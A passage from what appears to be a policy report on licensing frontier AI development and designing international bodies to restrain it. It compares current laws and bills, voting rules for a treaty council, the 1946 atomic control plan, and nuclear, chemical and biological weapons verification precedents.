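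One licence could cover both training and release, or each could need its own. Reactor builders have traditionally needed a construction permit and then an operating licence. But by the second decision the plant is built and its owner has spent billions, so a refusal is very painful. The case for separate licences is still strong for AI, because most of the evidence about a model becomes available only after training. A licence for release alone would not cover what a company does with a model before releasing it. An authority could therefore license training in stages, with a stop for tests after a set amount of computation, and require further approval for internal use and for release. The Sanders–Casar bill goes some way towards this. Companies would need authorisation to develop an advanced model and separate approval to deploy it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful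 AI in the US*.

### Conditions, inspection and withdrawal

Most approvals would come with conditions. An AI licence might cap the amount of computation, require strong protection against theft of the weights, or require the developer to report incidents. Conditions let an authority approve a project it would otherwise refuse, as with Niakan's ethics review, but each one adds to what inspectors have to check.

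The NRC stations resident inspectors at nuclear plants and moves them after some years so that they do not grow too close to plant staff. AI companies have begun to accept embedded evaluators, who play a similar role, but so far only by invitation. The NRC also decided in this year's reorganisation to merge its licensing and inspection teams, to create what it called a single point of accountability. People who know the original safety case will notice sooner when a plant departs from it, but they may be slower to conclude that they should never have approved it.

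A licensing authority has to be able to suspend licences quickly. The HFEA can suspend a licence for up to three months on reasonable suspicion. In March 2024 it suspended the licence of the Homerton, a London fertility clinic, after errors in the clinic's freezing process may have destroyed embryos. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the new department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it.

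Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to go to a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, and no other department or official could suspend one. The company has some reason to be wary. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that US export restrictions cut off access to two of its models from 12 June until 30 June. The Defense Department had earlier labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a label Anthropic is challenging in court. In Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warned that if the government has a role in choosing who gets early access to models, it could use that role against companies in conflict with the administration.

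Review by a judge does protect against that. But the draft also requires imminent risk on a very large scale, and Anthropic, which wrote it, would be subject to the law. An authority could instead suspend a system first and go before a judge within days, which would limit the damage from either wrongly suspending a system or wrongly leaving it running. Fuller appeals could be heard after the system is off.

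Revoking a licence is the last resort. It can shut down a reactor, but it may not achieve much with AI because someone may already have copied the model. The authority would have to supervise the destruction of the model's weights, as Sanders and Casar propose for superintelligence. This would work only if the developer had kept the weights secure from the start.

Revoking a large company's licence would also be expensive for many people. The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80% of which it cannot cancel. Investors and suppliers would press any regulator hard not to cut off the revenue meant to pay for that computing. Sanders and Casar would impose a "corporate death penalty" on violators, but officials may hesitate to use such a severe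 sanction. They would also need smaller penalties, such as fines or a temporary cut in permitted computation.

### How far AI law goes

The best-known early proposal for AI licensing came from Anderljung and colleagues in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), whose contributors included researchers at universities, think tanks and AI companies. They argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and that models spread quickly once they exist. They called for safety standards, registration and reporting to keep regulators informed, and a way to make developers comply. One option they suggested was that a government might require a licence to deploy a frontier model and perhaps to develop one. They acknowledged that this could slow innovation, favour large companies and let companies capture the regulator. Sam Altman had already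 asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023.

More than three years later, no law in force in the European Union, the United States or China requires AI developers to get permission before training a model.

The European Union has the strongest powers over general-purpose models. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training compute has passed, or will pass, 10^25 FLOP, but it does not have to wait for a response before training or releasing the model. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order changes and have a model withdrawn from the market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

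California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's takes effect in January 2027 and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois also has one. China comes closest to a licence for release, because companies must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms before offering many generative AI services to the public. Chinese officials look largely at content, and the rule exempts research that a company keeps in-house.

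At federal level, Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* in June. Developers may voluntarily show the government a powerful model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency decides which models count, using a classified benchmark, so a developer has to ask whether its model qualifies. Under the order's terms, nothing in this scheme authorises mandatory licensing. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which cannot be enforced in court. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

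| Rule or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Permission before training? | Permission before release? | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | No | No | European Commission |
| California, Illinois and New York laws | Enacted; New York's starts in January | No | No | No licensing body; states rely on penalties |
| China's generative AI rules | In force | No | Yes, for many public services | Chinese regulators |
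| June executive order | In force, voluntary | No | No | Nobody, under this scheme |
| White House Accord | Signed, voluntary | No | No | The companies themselves |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill | No | No | Federal government |
| Anthropic's draft | Not introduced | No | No | A federal judge |
| Sanders–Casar bill | In committee | Yes | Yes | New federal department |

The June order also shows how an industry can influence regulation before a regulator exists. An early draft would have made vetting mandatory, and a later one gave the government 90 days with each model. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* describes how industry members and Trump's advisers, including the technology investor David Sacks, lobbied against the draft, and how the final order gave companies a large say in which models it would cover. The administration already opposed heavy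 regulation, so the lobbying doesn't prove capture. But a licensing authority would face the same pressure every time it revised a rule.

Companies also lobby for regulation. On the day of Trump's executive order, OpenAI called for mandatory government testing of the most powerful models before release. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that OpenAI's motives were mixed, because mandatory reviews favour large, well-funded companies and could shut cheap Chinese models out of the American market. A rule that helps incumbents may still be good, and having fewer developers helps a restraint regime somewhat because they are easier to inspect. However, the remaining companies also become more powerful and harder to refuse.

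Several bills now compete in Congress. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would cover developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It originally barred states from adding certain duties, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting it to let stricter state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her new version would also require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. In the Senate, negotiators have discussed a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

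The dispute over whether federal law should override state law also affects licensing. A company that needed fifty state licences would in practice follow the strictest state's rules, but a single national licence that replaced them would leave nobody to step in if the national authority failed. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected to a proposed three-year bar on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

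Only the Sanders–Casar bill would require a licence in the full sense. Nobody could train or fine-tune an advanced system until the new department was fully staffed and had written its rules. Officials would not have to improvise while companies kept developing new systems, but a president who disliked the law could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or end it early by filling them with people who would approve everything. The bill would also ban superintelligence, which its sponsors define to include systems that match human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Some companies might say that their current models already meet this definition, and others would deny it to stay legal.

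Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won both chambers, and Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. The new majorities are still short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

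### Who can dismiss the regulator

Congress used to protect some regulators from the president by allowing him to dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court accepted this for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935. In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners without claiming any such cause, and on 29 June 2026 the Court upheld the dismissals 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026) explains that the protection now survives only for an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power".

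According to CBS News' *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling*, the decision affects more than two dozen multi-member agencies but treats the Federal Reserve differently. A licensing authority could hardly qualify for the same exception, since it grants permissions, inspects companies and punishes violations. The law gives members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission the same protection from firing that members of the Federal Trade Commission had, in the same words. Trump had already fired one nuclear commissioner, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025.

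Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that such officials "exercise the president's power, not their own, and thus must be responsible to him". This reasoning has some democratic appeal, because voters can remove a president but not a commissioner. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that the Court had given the president "a power unknown even to the English Crown", as Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies* (2026) reports. A president could have an AI licence refused to a company that had opposed him, or granted to one that had helped him.

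Export licences for AI chips, which the Commerce Department issues under direct presidential control, give some idea of the risk. Lau and colleagues report that by May the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had yet shipped under these approvals. The buyers included Tencent and Alibaba, which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. Commerce agents had also spent months investigating a major Nvidia customer for suspected smuggling, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case went to the Justice Department. The department says it followed proper procedure. None of this proves political favour, but it explains why several members of Congress no longer trust the licensing office to decide on the merits.

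American legislators can still make an AI authority more resistant to political pressure. They could write the main threshold into the statute, as Parliament did with the 14-day limit on embryo research, require the authority to publish reasons for every decision, and leave long suspensions to judges, whom a president cannot fire. Sanders and Casar would add a board of outside experts, whose members might keep some protection from dismissal if they only gave advice. A president could still dismiss the head of the authority for refusing a licence, but would have to do so in public, with the experts' advice on the record.

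## Choosing the form of the international body

A national authority can license only the developers in its own country. If the United States and China each had one, neither would know whether the other's officials had studied a safety case before approving it. An international body could solve this problem by reviewing the work of national regulators, sending its own inspectors, or owning the data centres itself. Each option would require governments to give up more control than the one before.

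Maas and Villalobos, in *International AI Institutions* (2023), reviewed 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorted them into seven models:

- building scientific consensus, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does
- building political consensus and setting norms, as the G7 does
- coordinating national policies
- enforcing standards or restrictions
- responding to emergencies
- carrying out joint research
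- distributing benefits or access

Several forms of international body would help a restraint regime but could not maintain a limit. A scientific panel, for instance, can tell governments how fast algorithms are improving but can't refuse anyone a licence. Maintaining a limit takes enforcement, close coordination between regulators, or a monopoly on the dangerous work. The main designs that offer one of these are an inspectorate, a certifier of national regulators, a network of safety institutes, a council of the leading powers, and a joint project.

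### An inspectorate

The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. About 180 countries belong to it. A 35-member board runs it, with some seats reserved for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. Most board decisions need a simple majority and some need two-thirds, so no country has a veto. Its regular budget is a little over €400 million a year.

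*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an International AI Agency with a dual mandate copied from the IAEA's. The agency would spread the benefits of frontier AI and ensure, as far as it could, that nobody developed or deployed the technology unsafely. Countries could let the agency monitor them remotely using cryptography, which might let them avoid showing inspectors their models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes researcher Haydn Belfield's related idea of a non-proliferation treaty for the most advanced AI chips.

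Promising to share the benefits of AI gives poorer countries a reason to join. But the agency would then have to both promote and regulate AI, the same kind of conflict of interest that ended the US Atomic Energy Commission. It could avoid the worst of this conflict by promoting access to existing models but not the development of new ones.

Enforcement is a bigger problem. The IAEA can only refer a violation to the UN Security Council, which may not act. In February 2006 its board voted 27 to 3 to report Iran. If a similar board reported the United States or China, even by the same margin, the accused country would veto any action in the Security Council.

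The IAEA applies its full inspections to countries without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers open only the civilian sites they choose. An AI inspectorate would have to concentrate on the strongest countries. Its most likely failure is inspecting countries with many chips less strictly than those with few.

### A certifier of national regulators

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would check regulators instead of developers. It would certify countries whose rules for civilian AI meet agreed minimum standards. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries AI chips.

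Governments that want to punish a violator usually have to act together, and each would prefer that others bear the cost. Trager and colleagues suggest requiring countries to enforce the trade bans in order to be certified. A country that kept trading with an uncertified country would then risk losing its own certificate, so governments would have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules.

Other industries already have bodies that judge regulators. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, puts a country in Category 2 if its aviation authority does not oversee airlines to international minimum standards (*IASA Results Definitions*). The FAA placed Mexico in that category in 2021, and Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States until the country left it in 2023. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, publishes a "grey list" of countries with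 "strategic deficiencies". After a successful visit to a listed country, its members decide by consensus whether to remove that country from the list, according to Uganda's Financial Intelligence Authority (2025).

Any country could join the body. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major powers might begin and draw in the rest through trade. The board would include countries with and without frontier AI, along with technical experts and civil society. If it followed FATF, it would decide by consensus. The organisation itself would be fairly cheap, because national regulators would do most of the work, though it could monitor companies for countries that lacked the staff. Most of the cost would fall on businesses that lost suppliers or customers. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a similar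 body that would also help countries meet the standards.

This design keeps commercial secrets within each country, since foreign inspectors would not normally enter a laboratory. Some evidence also supports relying on trade. Scholefield and colleagues cite research finding that treaties have worked better when they concern trade or finance and include a means of enforcement.

But the proposal excludes military AI. Trager and colleagues argued in 2023 that private companies led the field and that military arms control would take longer. A government could exploit the exclusion by moving its most dangerous project into the defence ministry. The import ban has also become harder to apply because so many companies now use AI to write software. A ban on every product that AI helped make would stop much of world trade, while a narrower ban would exert less pressure.

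The most likely failure is that nobody dares to decertify a great power. After the 2022 invasion, Ukraine asked FATF several times to blacklist Russia. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023, but its members could not agree to blacklist it.

### A network of safety institutes

Scholefield and colleagues propose building on government institutes, most of which already exist. Nine countries and the European Union formed an international network of them in 2024. The institutes would set and revise the compute threshold, test models at intervals during development, and order pauses, which governments would have to enforce.

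Each government would pay for its own institute. Britain's, one of the largest, costs about £66 million a year. Countries without the money or expertise could share a regional institute. Only public bodies whose staff have security clearance would run the most intrusive tests, in which evaluators examine a model's inner workings. Accredited private companies could audit a developer's security and management.

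The proposal does not include a voting rule for when institutes disagree, which matters because they won't all see the same evidence. An institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, so the others would have to accept its results. The most likely failure is that an institute under pressure from its government approves a model from a domestic company the government favors, and no other institute has enough access to show that the approval was wrong.

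Aviation regulators also rely on one another's certificates, but they can act alone when they lose confidence. China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, a day after the second crash, and Europe followed on the 12th. The American regulator, which had certified the plane, waited until the 13th. A foreign institute could keep a suspect model out of its own market, but it could not stop the developer from using the model at home.

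China is not in the network and has no single official institute, but researchers have identified five Chinese organisations that together do the equivalent work. These organisations could exchange test results with the network long before anyone agreed to give it the power to pause a project.

### A council of two powers

The MIRI draft makes the United States and China the first members of an Executive Council, which sets policy, adopts the budget, approves inspections of suspected violations and appoints a Director-General. The Director-General runs a Coalition Technical Body, which tracks chips, monitors their use, classifies research and reviews training runs. Other countries can join the agreement without joining the council. The council may invite some of them to its debates and show them sensitive information, but they have no vote.

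Every new decision by the council needs consensus, and each member can veto decisions by the technical body. The Director-General serves a four-year term and can serve a second. Recalling the Director-General is a council decision, so neither the United States nor China could do it alone. But either could block the appointment of a successor and leave the office empty.

The technical body has considerable power as long as neither country objects. It can order a training run to pause if monitoring finds worrying capabilities. In an emergency, the Director-General can immediately change the compute thresholds, the limit on unmonitored chips or the boundaries of restricted research. Such a change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. The draft does not make clear whether a member could veto the change sooner. If so, the emergency power would offer much less protection.

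Council members would pay the whole regular budget, so the two powers would split it at first. They would also keep their own intelligence services and verification programmes. Scher and colleagues centralise only what two rivals can't do separately, such as maintaining a common set of limits. They acknowledge that other powerful countries will join only if the agreement suits their interests, and they leave the council's eventual membership to negotiation. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear sites under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA.

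Of the treaty bodies, this is the one the two powers seem most likely to accept, because neither could be outvoted. For the same reason, its most likely failure is deadlock. Inspectors from both countries must approve every monitored training run, so a dispute over tariffs or Taiwan could delay the training of a medical model in Boston.

### A joint project

Governments could also allow only one laboratory, which they own jointly, to build the most powerful AI systems. Scholefield and colleagues describe several versions of this. Tolga Bilge's treaty would reserve training above 10^23 FLOP for a Joint AI Safety Laboratory and cap that laboratory's training at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Miotti and Akash Wasil would give a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, the sole right to train above 10^24 FLOP.

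CERN, the European physics laboratory, gives each member state one vote and costs less than $2 billion a year. A laboratory at the AI frontier would cost far more. Anthropic's reported computing commitments alone come to about $52 billion a year, more than 25 times CERN's cost. A joint project with no competitors could work more slowly and cheaply, but it would still need enough computation to study the systems people worry about.

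Rivals have shared expensive science before. The United States, China and Russia all belong to ITER, the fusion reactor under construction in France. Its members supply many of the parts themselves so that each learns the technology, which has helped to make the project very late and over budget. Delay would matter less in a project meant to restrain development, but sharing knowledge would be a greater concern, because a member that withdrew would take its scientists and everything they had learned.

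That is one likely way for a joint project to fail. Another is that its scientists build superintelligence too early, with no outside regulator strong enough to stop them. Scholefield and colleagues therefore do not exempt an international laboratory. A joint project would be easier to defend if a separate body had to license its work.

### The plan of 1946

Governments have seriously considered international ownership of a dangerous technology once before. In January 1946, five months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US Secretary of State asked a committee under Dean Acheson to work out how the world might control atomic energy. Acheson appointed a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. The board's other members were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and three industrial executives. Their *Report on the International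 Control of Atomic Energy*, known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, came out in March.

The consultants considered a treaty in which countries would promise not to make bombs and admit inspectors to check, but rejected it for three reasons. Making fuel for power stations involves much the same steps as making bombs, so inspectors at a lawful plant would have to judge what its owners intended. As long as countries ran such plants themselves, each would fear that the others were preparing to convert theirs to making bombs, and would prepare to do the same. The inspectors would also have to know as much as the people they were watching, and Oppenheimer's colleagues doubted that first-rate scientists would spend their careers as policemen.

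The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium mines and run every plant that made dangerous material. It would also do research, including on bombs, to attract good scientists and learn of new dangers before anyone else. Countries and companies could do safer work under licence.

Under this arrangement, inspectors would no longer have to judge a country's intentions. Only the authority could lawfully run a uranium enrichment plant, so any national plant they found would be a violation, whatever its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries. If one country seized the plants on its territory, the others would have warning and would have plants on theirs.

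The report had weaknesses. The consultants hoped to "denature" nuclear fuel so that nobody could easily use it in a bomb, which proved too optimistic. They also wrote little about punishing a country that broke the rules.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch insisted on replacing international ownership of mines with a looser form of control and on making penalties swift and certain. On 14 June he told the commission that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". Under his plan, the five permanent members of the Security Council, including the Soviet Union, would have lost their veto over punishment for atomic violations. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the control system was working.

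The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later by proposing the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss controls. The veto would stay. In Moscow's view, Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to open its mines and factories to a body with a pro-American majority while the Americans kept the only bombs. On 1 July, during the negotiations, the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll. At the end of December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed Soviet agreement, which never came, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

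Acheson thought abolishing the veto was a serious mistake. No United Nations vote could make a great power accept punishment without a war, so abolishing the veto added little to the plan and made it look like a threat. He was probably right, but keeping the veto might not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945 and showed no sign of wanting to stop. The order of the steps would also have remained a problem, since one side had to give up an advantage before it could be sure of the other.

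The consultants' case for ownership applies quite well to AI, because the same chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one, and an inspectorate would struggle to recruit people who understood frontier AI. Scholefield and colleagues report that Wasil and other researchers have argued that a joint research project might help attract such people. The MIRI draft gets part of the benefit of public ownership without requiring it, by prohibiting any cluster of more than 16 H100s outside a declared facility, regardless of its use.

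Full ownership would be much harder now than in 1946, when there was no private nuclear industry to buy out. AI companies have shareholders, customers and enormous debts to suppliers. But the balance between the powers is more favourable than when Baruch presented his plan, because the United States then had a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Today both governments would be giving up something they could otherwise expect to have soon.

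### Who could block a change

Maas and Villalobos leave open whether an AI body should decide by consensus or majority. Suppose, for example, that a council has fifteen members, including the United States and China. Its inspectors find that algorithms have become ten times as efficient in a year, and the Director-General proposes to lower the threshold for banned training runs from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP. Twelve members agree, but China and two others refuse because they suspect the change would lock in an American lead.

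The proposal fails if the vote must be unanimous. If ten votes are enough, it passes and binds China. If the United States and China must both consent, it fails, and it would fail even if only China opposed it.

Suppose the council lowers the ban, and two years later eleven members want to return to 10^24 because safety research has gone well. The United States and three others think it is too soon. A unanimity rule would block the change, as would a two-power veto. Under the ten-vote rule, the eleven could loosen the ban over American objections.

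A rough calculation shows how often each rule would give the right result. It assumes that members decide independently, and that each has an 80% chance of supporting a necessary tightening and a 30% chance of supporting a mistaken loosening.

| Rule in a council of fifteen | Who can block a tightening | Who can block a loosening | Chance that a necessary tightening passes | Chance that a mistaken loosening passes |
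|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Any one member | Any one member | 4% | Almost 0% |
| Ten votes | Any six members | Any six members | 94% | 0.4% |
| Consent of the United States and China only | Either of the two | Either of the two | 64% | 9% |
| Eight votes to tighten, thirteen to loosen | Any eight members | Any three members | 99.6% | Almost 0% |

Real governments vote in blocs, so the true figures would be less extreme. Still, the two-power veto does worse than the ten-vote rule in both directions. Its advantage is that the two powers might sign up to it. They would be reluctant to join a body that could outvote them on a matter of survival, and if they did, they might leave after the first serious defeat. Adding members to the MIRI council would not help, because each would bring another veto. With five members and the same 80% chance, a necessary tightening would pass only 33% of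 the time.

Deadlock also favours members that want looser limits. A fixed threshold becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve, so a member can get looser limits by voting against every change.

Negotiators could reverse this by changing what happens when the council cannot agree. The treaty could lower the threshold each year by the rate of progress that inspectors had measured, unless the council voted to stop it. A single veto would then protect the limit instead of eroding it. The two powers would still have to agree on how to measure the rate, and a country that expected to lose the argument over the threshold would dispute the measurements instead. The treaty could also require fewer votes to tighten the limit than to loosen it, as in the last row of the table. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals already lets a qualified majority tighten existing controls for every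 member.

### What exists in December 2026

No international body has the power to limit the training of AI models. In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which covers military AI. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and report each year on AI's risks and opportunities without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue is a meeting of governments and others, with sessions scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

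The panel could help governments agree on how fast algorithms are improving, which any council would need to know. But much of the data the panel would need belongs to companies, and Maas and Villalobos report a concern that researchers studying digital technology can't get data as freely as climate scientists can.

The United States opposes this approach. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that his government rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. China has publicly taken the opposite position, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai.

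Washington has been more willing to deal with Beijing directly. After Trump met President Xi in September 2026, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. The Chinese statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments have not agreed to limit anything. Of the five designs, the two-power council is closest to this diplomacy, but an American administration that distrusts international bodies would have to give a Chinese inspector a veto over American training runs.

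US-Soviet arms control is a precedent for starting small. The two countries set up their hotline in June 1963, signed the partial test ban that August, and agreed to limit their missiles only in 1972. Scher and colleagues also propose beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. With AI, there may not be nine years to get from such measures to limits.

### A convention at a threshold

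If governments won't build the body now, they could agree in advance on when to meet and build it. Forethought, a research group, has published a work-in-progress proposal for this. Experts would choose a threshold to mark the start of an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI greatly speeds up technological development, including its own. A panel of leading experts would judge when the world had crossed that threshold, using technical benchmarks, AI investment and economic data as evidence.

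The United States would commit in advance to pause frontier development at that point for a month and hold a convention. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not steal models. The delegates would draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, the protection of democracy once machines could replace soldiers and police, and the rights of any digital beings. They could also extend the pause. Forethought expects that the United States would still have the final say, much as it did over the United Nations Charter.

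A fixed trigger turns a gradual change into an event that politicians can prepare for. By the time it is reached, the danger should be easier to see, and delegates could use better AI in their work. A month's delay would also shorten the United States' lead over China by only a small part.

But a month is very short, given that the commission that debated Baruch's plan had more than six months and a much narrower subject. Forethought replies that most of the drafting could happen in advance, as it often does for a new country's constitution. It also concedes that the plan helps mainly if the explosion lasts months or a few years. The convention would meet too late if AI improved much faster, and ordinary diplomacy could cope if AI improved slowly.

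The hardest problem is that the United States might soon be powerful enough to ignore any treaties it had signed. Forethought suggests building enforcement into the treaties, perhaps by requiring further development to take place in an international project. Other countries would have to secure such enforcement during the convention, while they could still withhold chip-making equipment or threaten retaliation.

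The panel would find it difficult to decide whether an explosion had begun. A reader of the proposal objected that the panel might declare one that was not happening, or that everyone might neglect the dangers of gradual progress while waiting for one that never came. Experts could already disagree about whether the threshold has been crossed. Governments would have to appoint the panel and agree on its voting rule before they knew which answer would suit them.

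## Checking that rivals comply

The members of any international body will want to know whether the others are keeping its rules. Its designers have to decide who employs the inspectors, where they may go, what they may report and who judges their findings. The treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons each settled these questions differently.

### Iraq's undeclared programme

Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons had to declare their nuclear material to the IAEA and let it check their declarations. Its inspectors work for the agency, not a government, though a country can turn down individual inspectors. For two decades they mostly compared declared material with the records, one plant at a time. In Iraq they regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre while scientists pursued a secret weapons programme in other buildings there. The programme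 came to light only in 1991, after Iraq had lost the Gulf War and the Security Council had ordered it to disarm.

The IAEA already had the authority to look beyond the material a country declared. When governments negotiated the standard inspection agreement, one of them proposed confining inspectors to declared material, and the others rejected the idea. The agreement also provided for special inspections at other places. But a belief took hold that the agency's authority stopped at declared material, and for twenty years it routinely inspected only that.

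After Iraq, the agency's board confirmed the wider authority and soon used it. Inspectors' findings did not match North Korea's declaration, and in February 1993 the board demanded access to two more sites. Better methods had exposed the discrepancy, but North Korea could still keep the inspectors out. It refused the demand, and the board reported it to the Security Council.

In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model for supplementary agreements with individual countries. It was part of a series of reforms that, as the IAEA (1999) described them, gave inspectors more information, access to more places and better tools. Inspectors can now enter a location within 24 hours, and sometimes on two hours' notice, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. They did so 183 times in 2018, out of 3,011 verifications in the field.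 Because these visits happen this often, a country can receive one without anyone taking it as an accusation.

Countries choose whether to accept the protocol. By the IAEA's count, it was in force in 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements by June 2025. Even in those states, ruling out secret work is slow. According to a summary by Japan's atomic energy agency, JAEA, the IAEA's conclusions for 2024 covered 137 countries that had both the protocol and a full inspection agreement. In 75 of them, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. In another 61, it found no sign that anyone had diverted declared material, but it was still assessing whether there was any undeclared material or activity.

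### A right that nobody has used

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which also employs its own inspectors, carried out more than 5,500 inspections in over 80 countries between April 1997 and June 2014. The American Chemical Society describes routine inspections as cooperative events in which inspectors verify what a country has declared. They can therefore miss undeclared activity, as nuclear inspectors had in Iraq.

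The negotiators tried to close this gap with the challenge inspection. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request an inspection of any site in another member country, and the accused government has no right to refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council, or 31 members, vote within 12 hours to stop it. The host may protect unrelated secrets, for example by covering equipment or logging off computers, while still trying to satisfy the inspectors.

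No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention had requested a challenge inspection by June 2026, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) by Scher, who is also the MIRI draft's lead author. In the convention's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations but did not request a challenge inspection. After a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, the United States and its allies launched airstrikes. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead, partly because one of the targets was a questionable choice.

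Requesting an inspection is risky for the accuser. The request may expose an intelligence source or provoke a retaliatory one, and if inspectors find nothing, the accused government may claim that they have cleared it. The right to request inspections may still have deterred violations, which would leave no trace in the record. But after almost thirty years without a request, the first would look like a grave hostile act. An AI inspectorate could avoid this by choosing some sites at random and letting its own staff order visits at short notice, so no government has to make the accusation.

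Verification also depends on what inspectors may report. In Syria, the OPCW's fact-finders could at first say whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. In 2018 the members voted to let the organisation's staff identify the attackers. Two years later, a new team found "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syrian government forces were responsible for several attacks in March 2017. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* notes that the staff had never before formally charged a member with using chemical weapons. The finding then went to the Executive Council, where governments decide how to respond. Separating the investigation from that decision protects the findings from a political vote, but this finding came three years after the attacks.

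### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, has no inspection body. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union, one of the convention's three official custodians, had already begun to set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes. Its weapons programme grew to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The American government suspected a leak but had no right to send inspectors.

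Western governments learned how large the programme was from a defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of the institutes and fled to Britain in 1989. American and British experts visited four sites in January 1991, and their hosts denied doing any weapons work. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Russia then agreed to further visits, but these lapsed within a few years without foreign experts ever seeing its military laboratories.

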